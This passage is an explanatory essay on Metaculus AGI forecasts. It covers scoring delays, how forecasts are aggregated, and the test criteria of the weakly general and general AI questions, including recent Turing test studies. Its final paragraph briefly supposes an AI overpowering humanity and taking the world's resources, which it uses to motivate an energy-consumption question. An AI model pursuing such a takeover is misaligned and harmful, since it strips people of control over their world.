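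Under this rule, even a perfect forecaster could score low on the general AI question, which isn't due to close until 2199. If it resolved on its mid-2026 median date, in November 2030, it would have been open for about ten years, and Metaculus would count the next 169 as zeros. A forecaster who had earned the best possible baseline score for a date question, +183, every day since the opening would end up with about +10. The median score on date and numerical questions was +14 when Metaculus published its figures in November 2023.

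The leaderboards add to the delay. According to Metaculus' *Medals FAQ*, each question is assigned to a period based on its scheduled closing date and stays there even if it resolves early. Without this rule, forecasters who expect events to happen soon would look better than they deserve for years, because only the questions they got right would have resolved. A score on the general AI question would therefore count towards a leaderboard ending in 2199 or later, if Metaculus has one.

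### Why the incentive is weak for AGI

The usual worry about forecasts of distant events is that scores give people little reason to forecast carefully. A score motivates people only if they expect to receive it, and AGI questions may stay open for decades.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that scoring forecasters improves their accuracy. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned forecasters to different incentives. Those scored with a proper rule against real outcomes were more accurate than a control group.

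The claim about decades is less secure. The median forecast for AGI is November 2030, so many forecasters must expect to wait only a few years. But the argument holds even if the wait is short, because the zeros would make the score tiny even if AGI arrived next year.

Delay could also distort the forecasts of people who do care about the score. For example, a forecaster might think AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, and value a score received after that half as much. If they report a probability p, their expected value is 0.5 × ln p + 0.25 × ln(1 − p), which is highest at p = 2/3. They do best by overstating the chance of early AGI, so the scoring rule is no longer proper for them. Doubt that Metaculus will still exist in fifty years is another incentive to overstate that chance, while the possibility that AGI leaves nobody to collect a score is an incentive to understate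 it. Probably very few people shade their forecasts for this reason, though, because so few points are at stake.

Prediction markets partly solve the problem of long waits, because traders can sell their shares before a question resolves. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, someone pays 50 cents for a share in the claim that the world will warm by at least two degrees by 2121. After ten years of rapid warming, the share sells for 80 cents. Metaculus has nothing comparable. If the crowd's forecast for an event moves from 2050 to 2030, a forecaster who said 2030 all along gains nothing until the question resolves.

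Researchers have devised ways to score forecasts before a question resolves. Karger and colleagues rewarded one group for predicting other forecasters' forecasts, and it was as accurate as a group scored against real outcomes. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* describes related rules that score a probability against a stand-in for the outcome. Either method could score forecasts on an AGI question within weeks. However, if the forecasters shared a mistake, these methods would reward them for repeating it.

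Many people still forecast on the AGI questions, so something other than the score must attract them. Habit may be part of the reason, since someone who already updates fifty forecasts can easily add another. Many are probably just interested in the answer, and someone planning a career around AI has good reason to think about it honestly. But neither motive creates a penalty for entering a date in ten seconds and never returning to it.

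Reputation is a stronger motive on Metaculus, but it depends mostly on questions that have resolved. To become a Pro Forecaster, a user normally needs at least 75 resolved questions and high leaderboard rankings, and an unresolved AGI forecast helps with neither. Comments can earn medals every year, but these depend on other users' votes, so a popular argument can win a medal whether or not it is right.

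The most promising argument for trusting long-range forecasts is that people learn on short-term questions and carry the skill over. Metaculus has records of who has been right about the near future, and Astral Codex Ten suggested asking those people about distant events, which "might be better than nothing". But the skill may not transfer, and even skilled forecasters have to work on each question, just as an expert in biased coins has to flip a new coin to learn its bias.

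Metaculus lists an early scoring date on the easier of its two AGI questions. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) opened on 18 January 2020 and has a "spot scoring time" of 20 January 2020. This looks like a default setting, since Metaculus' *Will Facebook implement a feature to explain their news feed algorithm* (2021) has the same two-day gap. The date only determines which forecast a spot score would use, and Metaculus still can't calculate the score until the question resolves. A spot score would avoid the long run of zeros, but only for people who forecast in the first two days. Even those people can't have been responding to the spot score, because Metaculus was still discussing this kind of scoring as a future idea in November 2023.

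## How many forecasts become one number

Weak incentives matter less if forecasters make different mistakes, because combining their forecasts can cancel the mistakes out. Metaculus says that people's separate information and biases generally balance out unless the whole group is biased in the same way. It is hard to know whether forecasters share a bias about AGI.

Imagine 1,900 people who each guess the year of some event. Their errors follow a bell curve and are typically about ten years in either direction. If the errors are independent, the average guess will typically be off by 10/√1,900 years, which is less than three months. But if everyone has also read the same persuasive essay, and it has made each guess five years too early, the average will be about five years too early as well. A million readers of the essay would do no better. The expected squared error of the average is

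b² + σ²/N

where b is the error that everyone shares, σ is the typical size of the individual errors, and N is the number of people. Only the second term shrinks as the crowd grows.

In the essay example, the average is still closer to the truth than about two-thirds of the guesses, and the rest are closer only by luck. A combined forecast can therefore be more accurate than most of the forecasts that went into it and still be off by five years.

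Real crowds also benefit because their members know different things. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) separates the gains from combining forecasts into lower noise, lower bias and better information. Metaculus also says that its combined forecast updates more often than most forecasters do, which helps when scores are averaged over time.

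### The Community Prediction, step by step

Metaculus calculates the Community Prediction as follows:

1. It takes each forecaster's latest forecast, leaving out withdrawn forecasts and, by default, forecasts by bots.
2. It numbers these forecasts from the oldest (1) to the newest (N).
3. It gives forecast number n a weight proportional to e^√n, so newer forecasts count for more.
4. On a yes-or-no question, it takes the weighted median of the probabilities. On a date or numerical question, it takes the weighted average of the forecasters' whole curves.

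An example in Metaculus's FAQ has three forecasters on a yes-or-no question. Alex enters 80% and Bailey 60%, and a day later Cedar enters 20%. The formula gives Alex 22% of the weight, Bailey 33% and Cedar 45%. The weighted median is the forecast at which the weights, added up from the lowest probability, pass half. Cedar's weight brings the total to 45% and Bailey's brings it to 78%, so the Community Prediction is 60%. It would still be 60% if Cedar had entered 1%, because a median resists outliers. When Bailey withdraws, the Community Prediction drops to 50%, halfway between the other two forecasts, even though neither has changed.

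The weights become very uneven in a large crowd. With 100 forecasters, the ten newest forecasts have 43% of the weight and the fifty oldest have less than 4%. If all of the roughly 1,900 forecasts on the general AI question still counted toward the combined date, the newest 60 would have half the weight and the newest 190 about 90%.

Metaculus wants the Community Prediction to respond to big changes in opinion while staying fairly insensitive to outliers. Its rule of thumb is that on a question with N forecasters, about √N people have to enter or update a forecast to change the result substantially. For 1,900 forecasters, that is about 44 people.

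*Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best of the best*, an EA Forum post by a Metaculus employee, points out that only the order of the forecasts affects their weights, not the time between them. On a busy question, 200 people may have forecast since last week. In a crowd of 1,900, a forecast with 200 newer ones would have less than a tenth of the newest forecast's weight. A two-year-old forecast on a quiet question could still be the newest and have the most weight.

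*Kairosis* (2024) proposes an alternative that looks for moments when opinion probably shifted and favours forecasts made since the latest shift. The paper uses a 2017 Metaculus question about whether Donald Trump would still be president in 2019. If nothing important has happened for months, a forecast's being a few weeks old is little reason to discount it, but a major event is good reason to discount all earlier forecasts.

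Even so, the simple recency weights seem to work. On about 850 resolved yes-or-no questions, they improved accuracy more than switching from a median to another kind of average did. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* compared several methods on 899 Metaculus questions and found that the choice of average made only a modest difference. Without recency weights, the median had a Brier score of 0.134 (lower is better), the mean of the probabilities 0.138, and the average of the logarithms of the odds 0.130. All three were far better than forecasting 36% on every question, which scored 0.230.

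### Two camps and one median

On date questions, averaging whole curves can make the median jump when the crowd's balance between early and late forecasts changes. For example, 100 people might forecast at the start of 2020 when AGI will arrive. Forty, the early camp, each enter a curve with a median at the start of 2028 and quartiles two years on either side. The other sixty, the late camp, each enter a curve with a median at the start of 2060 and quartiles ten years on either side. The curves are logistic, the bell-like shape that Metaculus's sliders produce.

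If w is the early camp's share of the weight, the combined probability that AGI has arrived by date t is

F(t) = w × A(t) + (1 − w) × B(t)

where the two camps' own probabilities are

A(t) = 1 / (1 + 3^(−(t − 2028)/2)) and B(t) = 1 / (1 + 3^(−(t − 2060)/10))

Solving for F = 25%, 50% and 75% gives these dates:

| Weight of early camp | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2028 | 2045 | 2063 |
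| 50% | 2027 | 2033 | 2060 |
| 60% | 2027 | 2030 | 2055 |

When the early camp has 40% of the weight, it has added almost all of its 40 percentage points to the combined probability by the late 2030s. The median is the date when that probability reaches 50%, and the late camp doesn't add the other 10 points until 2045. When the early camp has 60% of the weight, it adds nearly all of the 50 points, and the median falls in 2030.

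The change from 40/60 to 60/40 therefore moves the median almost fifteen years earlier and the upper quartile less than eight years earlier. The median moves so far because it crosses the gap between the camps, where there is little probability. In the 40/60 case, the combined curve has less than 1 percentage point of probability per year around 2045, compared with more than 5 around 2028.

This can happen without anyone changing their mind. Metaculus has a button for "reaffirming" a forecast, which enters the same forecast again with today's date. If the two camps' forecasts are evenly mixed in age and nine of the forty forecasters in the early camp reaffirm theirs, that camp's share of the weight rises from 40% to about 60%. Eight newcomers who agree with the early camp would have much the same effect.

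A headline would probably read "Forecasters now expect AGI fifteen years sooner." Readers can partly check this against the quartiles, because if everyone in the late camp had moved their forecast fifteen years earlier, the upper quartile would have moved fifteen years too. But quartiles alone can't show why a forecast moved, since a mixture of new forecasters and changed minds can produce almost any pattern. The number of forecasters on the real AGI questions has grown by hundreds, so both may have contributed.

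Other ways of combining the same forecasts would give different dates. Averaging the camps' median dates instead of their curves would give 2047 at first and 2040 after the change. Taking the median of everyone's individual median would give 2060 and then 2028. Averaging the curves preserves the split between people who expect AGI soon and those who expect it much later, while averaging the dates produces a year in the 2040s that neither camp thinks is especially likely.

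### The Metaculus Prediction

In 2017 Metaculus introduced a second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction. Unlike the Community Prediction, it gave more weight to forecasters with better records and "extremised" the result by pushing probabilities towards 0 or 1. The exact formula was proprietary.

The weights came from a reputation score. According to *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best of the best*, new forecasters started at −0.5, and each resolved question moved their reputation up or down depending on how many points they earned compared with others. Someone who joined a question late usually earned few points, so even a good late forecast could lower their reputation.

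The case for extremising is that forecasters may each have only part of the evidence. Suppose two people start at 50% and each finds a different, independent piece of evidence that raises their probability to 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. Their average is 75%, but someone who had seen both pieces would multiply the odds to get 9 to 1, or 90%. Extremising moves the average away from 50% to bring it closer to that figure. If both people had read the same article, though, 75% would be right and 90% would be overconfident.

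Extremising therefore helps most when forecasters have separate information and are too cautious as a group. The Metaculus crowd was underconfident by 22% before 2020 on the site's own measure, but by only 4% over the next couple of years, so a correction that suited the earlier forecasts could easily have been too strong for the later ones. Metaculus forecasters also share much of their information already, because they can see the Community Prediction and read each other's comments.

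The Metaculus Prediction was usually slightly better than the Community Prediction. Across all questions, its Brier score was 0.122 against the Community Prediction's 0.127, according to a comment on *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*. For questions that resolved in 2021, Metaculus reports 0.107 against 0.108. On AI, the Metaculus Prediction did better on yes-or-no questions but slightly worse on questions about dates and quantities. Discussing those results, a Metaculus researcher said that the crowd had been overconfident on the worst-scoring date and quantity questions and that extremising had made this worse.

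Using forecasters' records can't supply information that none of the forecasters has. Lehmann tested the Metaculus Prediction on 13 questions about whether a currency would fall past some threshold, and compared it with a random walk, a simple model in which each day's exchange rate equals the previous day's plus a random change. The Metaculus Prediction had an average squared error of 0.0725, much better than the 0.25 for always saying 50% but worse than the random walk's 0.0421. Currency traders have already acted on most of the available information about exchange rates, so forecasters have little to add, however good their records.

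Metaculus hid the Metaculus Prediction while a question was open, so the live AGI dates that people quote come from the Community Prediction. Metaculus deprecated the Metaculus Prediction in November 2024, and users can now see it only in a tool called the Aggregation Explorer.

Similar adjustments are still useful for AI systems that make forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes several that use Platt scaling, which learns from past results how far to stretch or shrink a set of probabilities. In one study it improved the Brier score from 0.0999 to 0.0934. Unlike a fixed push towards 0 or 1, Platt scaling can also make forecasts more cautious if past ones were overconfident. But it needs past results, and there are none for the arrival of AGI.

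### Does a bigger crowd help?

Metaculus could use only its best forecasters' predictions and ignore the rest. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best of the best*, written by a Metaculus employee, tested this on 1,033 yes-or-no questions, each with at least 50 forecasters. For each question, it selected the 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30 forecasters with the best reputations before the question opened, and combined their forecasts in the same way as the Community Prediction.

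These select groups never clearly beat the full crowd. The best five did worse than everyone else combined, while groups of 20 or more did better, but only on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters. Removing the forecasters with the lowest reputations also made the combined forecast slightly worse, which mildly surprised the author. One possible reason is that newcomers started with a low reputation, so this may have removed new forecasters more than bad ones.

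The test favours large crowds in one respect, because scores covered the whole life of a question. A crowd of 200 will include someone who updates when news arrives, while ten good forecasters may all be away. The result supports keeping a large crowd for a forecast that has to stay current for years. It is weaker evidence that 200 casual forecasters would beat ten excellent ones who all worked on the question the same afternoon.

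More evidence on crowd size comes from 626 yes-or-no questions that ran for less than a year. The Community Predictions were scored a quarter of the way through each question, before most of the late news could make the answer obvious. On average, the Brier score was 0.012 lower for each doubling of the number of forecasters. At that rate, going from 8 to 128 forecasters would improve the score by about 0.048, roughly the difference between well-calibrated forecasts of 73% and 82%. But the 95% confidence interval for each doubling ran from −0.026 to +0.002, so the data are also consistent with no improvement.

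Popular questions may also be easier, so it helps to follow the same questions as they gain forecasters. On 163 questions whose answers weren't already nearly certain, the average Brier score was 0.236 with two forecasters, 0.197 with eight and 0.179 with 32. Some of that improvement probably came from news in the meantime. Most of the improvement came between two and eight forecasters, which suggests that a forecast by ten people deserves more trust than one by three, but that going from ten to thirty adds much less.

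The same data provided a test for herding, in which forecasters copy the number they see. If later forecasters had mostly copied the median, the spread of forecasts should have narrowed as more people joined, but it hardly changed. The middle half of the forecasts spanned 22 percentage points when a question had four forecasters and 21 points when it had 32. The median also kept moving, by an average of about 7 points between the 16th forecaster and the 32nd.

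Some forecasters do copy. They enter the current median more often than chance would predict, even after allowing for their preference for multiples of five. The spread of forecasts suggests only that copying doesn't become much more common as more people forecast on a question, at least up to 32 forecasters.

None of this evidence comes from questions that ask for a date or stay open for decades. It is weak support for the claim that 1,900 people forecast AGI much more accurately than 200 would. With that many people, random errors are already small, and most of the remaining error is likely to be shared.

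### What the median and quartiles leave out

A copied forecast counts as much as a carefully researched one, and it may count for more if it is newer, because recent forecasts get more weight. Copies also make a crowd look larger than it is. If half of 1,900 forecasters copied what they saw, only the other half would supply independent information, but the page would still show 1,900. Forecasters who want to avoid being influenced can hide the Community Prediction in their settings.

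The recency weights probably leave a forgotten forecast from 2021 with very little influence on the AGI dates, but they give recent forecasts a great deal. If a widely shared story about a new AI model brings 44 new forecasters to a question with 1,900 standing forecasts, the newcomers will have about 40% of the weight. Their forecasts may reflect something important they noticed, or only the kind of people who read such stories.

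The median and quartiles can also hide how much people disagree. In the two-camp example with equal weights, the median is in 2033, but the early camp gives that year only a 2.5% chance and the late camp 0.5%. None of the 100 forecasters has a curve centred near 2033, so the median doesn't represent a typical forecaster's view.

The quartiles in that example, 2027 and 2060, could also come from a crowd in complete agreement. Metaculus lets a forecaster combine up to five curves, so all 100 people could enter the same curve, with one hump around 2028 and another around 2060. The Community Prediction would be identical, but it would describe people who are all unsure instead of two groups who are fairly sure and disagree. It would also be much steadier, because any number of the forecasters could reaffirm their forecasts without moving the median.

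## Turning "artificial general intelligence" into a question that can be settled

Forecasters can disagree about when AGI will arrive simply because they mean different things by it. One may be thinking of a program that can hold a conversation and pass exams, another of a machine that could replace any worker. Metaculus can't score either forecast until it defines AGI by conditions that somebody can check, a step forecasters call operationalization.

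The more fully a question's conditions capture what people mean by AGI, the harder they tend to be to check. Metaculus once asked whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of its release. The answer, No, was easy to establish, but the question covered only what a company would announce. A question about when AI will be able to do everything a person can do would come much closer to the usual meaning, but nobody would know how to resolve it. The same difficulty arises in business. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) mentions a dispute between Microsoft and OpenAI over the meaning of AGI in their $13 billion contract.

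Each of Metaculus's two main AGI questions has four tests that a single AI system must pass. People can check, at least in principle, whether a system has passed each test, and the assumption is that only a fairly general system could pass all four.

### The weakly general AI question

Aguirre wrote the easier question under the name Anthony. It seems to have started with a grander title, because its web address still contains the words "first artificial general intelligence system". Quotations of the question from earlier years also include a definition of "an artificial general intelligence", whereas the text now defines only an "AI system". Some older reports of a Metaculus date for AGI therefore probably refer to what is now the weakly general question.

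The full criteria appear in a copy of Metaculus' *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020). Aguirre chose tests he thought a typical college-educated person could easily pass.

**A Turing test.** In a Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Aguirre's standard is a test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize". The Loebner Prize was a chatbot contest that ran from 1991 to 2019, with conversations of 5 to 25 minutes, depending on the year. According to Temtsin and colleagues, the best chatbot received a bronze medal, and a silver medal worth $25,000 was reserved for a chatbot that fooled half the judges when they compared it with a person. No chatbot ever won silver. The contest ended before the question opened, so somebody has to decide which later experiments are of the right type.

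**Common sense.** The system must score at least 90% on a version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as Winogrande, a larger set of problems. In a typical problem, "The vase didn't fit in the box because it was too big", the reader has to work out that "it" means the vase. If "big" is changed to "small", "it" means the box.

**School mathematics.** The system must reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admissions exam. In 2016 that took a score of 600 out of 800. The system may use only images of the exam pages. Its training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams, which makes it harder to pass by remembering old exams. Other mathematics problems are allowed if they are arguably distinct from SAT problems.

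**A video game.** The system must learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen, using the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play. The player looks for keys and opens doors while avoiding deadly traps. The game is difficult for AI systems that learn by trial and error because rewards are rare. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) explains that a player can finish the first level after visiting 15 of its 24 rooms, so training a system to finish the level does little to make it explore the other nine.

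A single "unified" system must pass all four tests. It should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or describe its progress during the game. Aguirre added this condition to rule out a bundle of specialised programs, each built for one test.

### The general AI question

Matthew Barnett wrote the harder question. Its tests only have to be possible for "at least some humans", so the bar is much higher than the level of a typical college graduate. The prediction site Manifold preserved an older wording in its own version, *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

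The Turing test in this version lasts two hours, and participants can send images and audio files as well as text. It is adversarial, which means the organisers tell the judges to ask difficult questions that favour the human participants and to try to unmask the machine. The system must pass "reliably", but a single demonstration is enough if Metaculus's administrators consider the test well designed.

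Barnett also included a physical task. The system must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, when given suitable robotic hardware and human-readable instructions. One successful demonstration is again enough.

The remaining tests use two sets of problems that Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, developed with colleagues. MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, including law, medicine and physics, and APPS contains programming problems. The system must solve at least 90% of the APPS problems at the level of a job interview on its first attempt. Barnett chose "strict" scoring, which requires a program to pass all of a problem's checks.

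Metaculus has since made the MMLU condition easier. In Manifold's copy, the system needs at least 75% in every subject and an average of 90%. In Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, a copy of the page from 15 March 2026, only the 90% average remains. Metaculus may have dropped the 75% minimum because MMLU's answer key contains mistakes, especially in virology, so a system could answer the virology questions correctly and still score below 75%. Forecasts from before and after the change refer to slightly different events.

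### Who decides

The weakly general question resolves if somebody demonstrates a system that passes all four tests, or if the developers of an existing system make a "confident credible statement" that it could pass them. If people dispute the claim, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote.

The same two routes can settle the general question, but so can the vote alone. As the text stands, Barnett and two experts he chooses "in good faith" could settle the question without waiting for a demonstration, a developer's statement or a dispute. Whichever of the three routes produces an answer first determines the outcome.

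A vote would give each question's author a lot of influence, since he would need only one of his two experts to agree with him. Neither author has an obvious reason to cheat, but both have public positions on how AI should develop. Aguirre campaigns against building AGI, and Barnett later co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, with Besiroglu. Because their outlooks differ so much, the two questions could also be judged by inconsistent standards.

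The date that counts is the first public description of the successful system, even if people recognise its success only later. In mid-2026, the Metaculus crowd gave a 25% chance that the weakly general question would resolve to a date before 23 September 2026. That could still happen after that day has passed, because a committee could decide in 2027 that a system described in August 2026 had been good enough.

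### What the Turing tests have found

Most of the published evidence on these criteria concerns conversation. In Jones and Bergen's *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), judges used a split screen with a person on one side and an AI on the other, and after five minutes had to choose the human. The participants were 126 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 158 people recruited online.

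*Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over a real person as the human 73% of the time. The model had instructions to play an introverted young person who knew internet slang. Judges picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, which had the same instructions, 56% of the time. When the researchers only told the models that they were taking part in a Turing test, the figures fell to 36% for GPT-4.5 and 38% for LLaMa. Judges picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

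Jones and Bergen recruited another 205 people for 15-minute tests, in which judges picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time. GPT-4.5 had scored 73% in five-minute tests, but OpenAI had withdrawn it by then. The change of model makes it impossible to tell how much the extra ten minutes mattered.

Temtsin and colleagues got the opposite result. They put judges and human contestants in separate rooms at a university in New Zealand and set no time limit. Judges identified GPT-4-Turbo as the machine in 36 of 37 games. For comparison, they also ran the game with which Alan Turing introduced his test in 1950, in which a man pretends to be a woman. Judges got only 16 of 37 of these games right.

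Temtsin and colleagues suggest that AI succeeded in earlier tests because the time limits were short. Their typical judge took 12 minutes to identify the machine, compared with the usual limit of five. But their own data showed no significant link between the length of a game and the judge's accuracy, although one wrong answer was too few to reveal much. The judges' success is more likely due to the model and its instructions. GPT-4-Turbo dates from 2023, and it was told to answer in formal language, which is an odd choice for a chatbot posing as a student.

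A newer model did much better in Finland. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected judges to identify ChatGPT 5.2, because AI developers have far less Finnish text than English to train on and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. After 36 games of 30 to 100 minutes, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Segersven and Henttonen asked the model to write its own instructions instead of writing a character for it, which weakens the objection that a human prompt writer deserves the credit.

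Many judges looked for the wrong clues. In 23 cases they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer, and they were right in only 2 of them. Questions that probed known weaknesses of AI worked better, so judges with the right training might have identified the model more often.

The Finnish games still fall some way short of Barnett's test. Judges asked an average of only five questions each, saw only text, and had no special instructions to be difficult. The software also gave the model the length of the human's answer so that it could write one of similar length. And 36 games are too few to show that judges were guessing, because the results are statistically compatible with judges who can identify the human about two times in three.

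Commercial AI systems have a further handicap in an adversarial test. A judge can ask for something that a company has trained its model to refuse, such as an insult or dangerous advice, and the refusal may reveal that the judge is talking to a machine. Developers could train a version without these restrictions, but they would gain little except a model that is better at passing as human.

### The criteria in late 2026

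The table compares both lists with AI as of December 2026. "Untried" means there seems to be no published attempt by a current general-purpose system.

| Question | Criterion | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | Loebner-style Turing test | Probably met | Judges chose GPT-4.5 over the human in most games |
| Weakly general | 90% on Winograd problems | Probably met | Well within the reach of current models |
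| Weakly general | SAT mathematics score | Met | GPT-4 passed the threshold in 2023 |
| Weakly general | Fewer than ten SAT exams in training | Untried | Developers gain nothing by leaving exams out |
| Weakly general | All 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* | Unmet | Specialised programs usually take too long; general systems haven't tried |
| Weakly general | One unified system | Untried | Nobody has put one system through all four tests |
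| General | Two-hour adversarial Turing test | Untried | Published tests are shorter or less demanding |
| General | Ferrari model | Untried | Robotics companies have more useful things to demonstrate |
| General | 90% average on MMLU | Met | Leading models have exceeded 90% since 2024 |
| General | 90% on APPS interview problems | Untried | Developers now report harder programming tests |
| General | One unified system | Untried | Nobody has put one system through all four tests |

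In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, counted three of the four tests for weakly general AI as passed, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd problems and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game. GPT-3 is a doubtful choice, because its developers reported scores a little under 90% on the original Winograd problems and under 80% on Winogrande. Current models are far stronger, so his count is probably right anyway.

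But Mollick's count combines three different models, while Aguirre's question requires a single model. The count also leaves out the limit on SAT exams in the training data. Developers train their models on vast amounts of internet text, which almost certainly include more than ten SAT exams. Removing them would take effort and bring no commercial benefit. Outsiders can't remove the exams, or even count them, because the companies don't publish their training data.

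*Montezuma's Revenge* is the requirement that AI programs most clearly miss. Aguirre allowed 100 hours of play, which is 21.6 million frames at the console's 60 frames per second. *TopoExplore* (2026) tested two programs that were built for this kind of game and learn by exploring. They reached the last of the 24 rooms in about 60% of runs, and the typical successful run took 42 or 43 million frames, or almost 200 hours.

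Researchers have done little testing of general-purpose language models on the game. *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system that combines a language model with trial-and-error learning, but tests it only in the first room, where the player fetches a key and opens a door.

Results from other games suggest that general models might do well if tested. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won NetHack, a notoriously difficult dungeon game, on its third attempt (Kenny, 2026, *An LLM Beat NetHack*). Tom's Hardware reported another success in *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours*. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) is closer to Aguirre's idea, because it measures how quickly AI learns an unfamiliar game. In one of its games, the player must remember rooms, keys and hazards to escape a dungeon. Anthropic's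 Opus 5 matched the best human's top score in every trial, usually by its second or third attempt, while the human needed five attempts.

These games don't test quite the same skills. NetHack waits for the player to move, and GPT-6 Astra played it through a text terminal. *Montezuma's Revenge* requires well-timed jumps, and the system may use only the picture on the screen. Aguirre's limit is on the equivalent amount of play, so a slow model could still compete if the organisers paused the game while it was thinking. The rules are also unclear about game guides. A language model has probably seen descriptions of all 24 rooms, and Aguirre set a limit on SAT exams in the training data but not on game guides.

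The word "unified" could also cause a dispute. GPT-6 Astra wrote the software that connected it to NetHack, including helper programs for tedious tasks. If a model wrote a small program that learned *Montezuma's Revenge* by itself, people would disagree about whether this was one system using a tool or the bundle of specialised parts that Aguirre wanted to exclude.

### Too strict and too lax

A system meets the criteria only when it has passed every test. If a system had an 80% chance of passing each of four tests by some date, and the tests were independent, it would have only a 41% chance of passing all four. The real tests aren't independent, since better AI helps with most of them, but the date still depends on whichever test is passed last. The forecast for weakly general AI has therefore become largely a forecast of when somebody will both get a general model to explore an old Atari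 game and vouch for the model's training data.

On Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet on No because the criteria included the Atari game and required a unified system. That is a sensible way to forecast whether the written criteria will be met, but it has little to do with how capable AI is.

The Ferrari model attracts a similar complaint. An AI that could do all office work would change the economy enormously, and many people would call it AGI even if it couldn't use a screwdriver, but it wouldn't meet Barnett's criteria. In defence of the criterion, much human work is physical, and people who imagine a machine that can do anything a person can do usually include working with its hands. Both views are reasonable, and they could lead to dates many years apart.

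The limit on SAT exams is harder to defend. It serves a good purpose, but an exam written after the model's training would serve it better. Aguirre's text requires an exam from about 2015 to 2020, so a new one wouldn't qualify unless Metaculus changes the wording or a committee interprets it generously.

Other critics think the questions are too easy. A commenter on *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, a post on the EA Forum, warned that the AGI question consisted of four tasks that AI had almost solved, and that solving them would not be enough to automate all human work. Neither list requires a system to manage a project for months, run a company or make a scientific discovery, so a system could pass every test without being able to keep a job.

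Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises a related worry, that a rigid model which couldn't develop truly new abilities might satisfy even the harder question. Traders put the chance that the question would prove too weak at 76%. But only seven people had taken part, and the market's creator will decide the result based on their opinion of the winning system.

Defenders reply that the tests are only samples of what a system can do, and that a single system able to converse, program, answer questions about law and build a model car could probably do much else. This is why both authors required one unified system.

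The reply works only if the system passes the tests in roughly the way a person would. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen explains that the models in his Turing test won by making human-like mistakes rather than by showing how much they knew. He thinks the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". If so, a pass is weaker evidence of general ability than Aguirre and Barnett could have expected in 2020.

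Both kinds of criticism can be right. The lists leave out long projects and original research, so the forecast dates could be too early for AGI in the ordinary sense. But the tests involving an Atari game and a model Ferrari could make the dates too late, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. AI may already be doing original research by the time somebody completes the last of these unusual tests, in which case it will no longer matter much that the criteria left research out.

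These problems also affect other questions. Metaculus asks how many months will pass between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI, and in mid-2026 the median forecast was 28 months. If the weakly general question stays open for an extra year because nobody has tested a model on *Montezuma's Revenge*, the measured gap will be a year shorter, even though AI progress is unchanged.

Some forecasters may also read only the question's title and give a date for AGI as they understand it, while others consider the specific criteria, such as those involving robots and Atari. The Community Prediction combines both kinds of forecast, so it doesn't correspond exactly to either definition.

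### Other ways to ask

An alternative is to ask about each test separately, which would show forecasters which test is delaying the combined question. Metaculus has done this for MMLU, but its question *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions across diverse fields* (2020) had attracted only 86 forecasters when its median was July 2025, a small fraction of the number on either AGI question.

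Barnett also wrote question 11861, which relies only on a Turing test but makes it harder. The test must be long, the judges must be well informed, and all the human participants must try to prevent the AI from passing. The question therefore doesn't need the Ferrari or the ageing sets of exam problems. A well-informed judge can use the whole conversation to test knowledge, reasoning and memory, so the test could cover much of what the lists cover separately.

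The pass mark is lower than it sounds. The AI passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human participants, which means just one person if there are five. If each judge names one suspected impostor, the AI passes as long as no more than half of them name it. Judges who guessed at random would name it only one time in six, so an AI could be named much more often than a typical human and still pass.

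Manifold based its largest AGI market on this question and on a similar bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. According to Manifold's *AGI When?*, the Metaculus median for the test was July 2028 when the market opened. But the question depends on somebody organising a demanding experiment, and a conversation test can't show whether an AI could carry out a project that takes weeks.

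Another of Barnett's questions uses world energy consumption instead of a test of AI. It asks when consumption will first exceed 130% of its level in every previous year. At a normal growth rate of about 2% a year, consumption takes some 13 years to rise by 30%, so an increase that large in a single year would mean something extraordinary had happened to the economy. The comparison with every previous year excludes an ordinary recovery, such as a rapid return to the old level after a war had halved energy use.

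The energy question is easy to check because statisticians already estimate world consumption and nobody has to decide whether a machine is intelligent. According to a discussion under *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, the question also covers a disaster that economic statistics could miss. If AI overpowered humanity and took the world's resources for its own goals, GDP might collapse while energy use soared.

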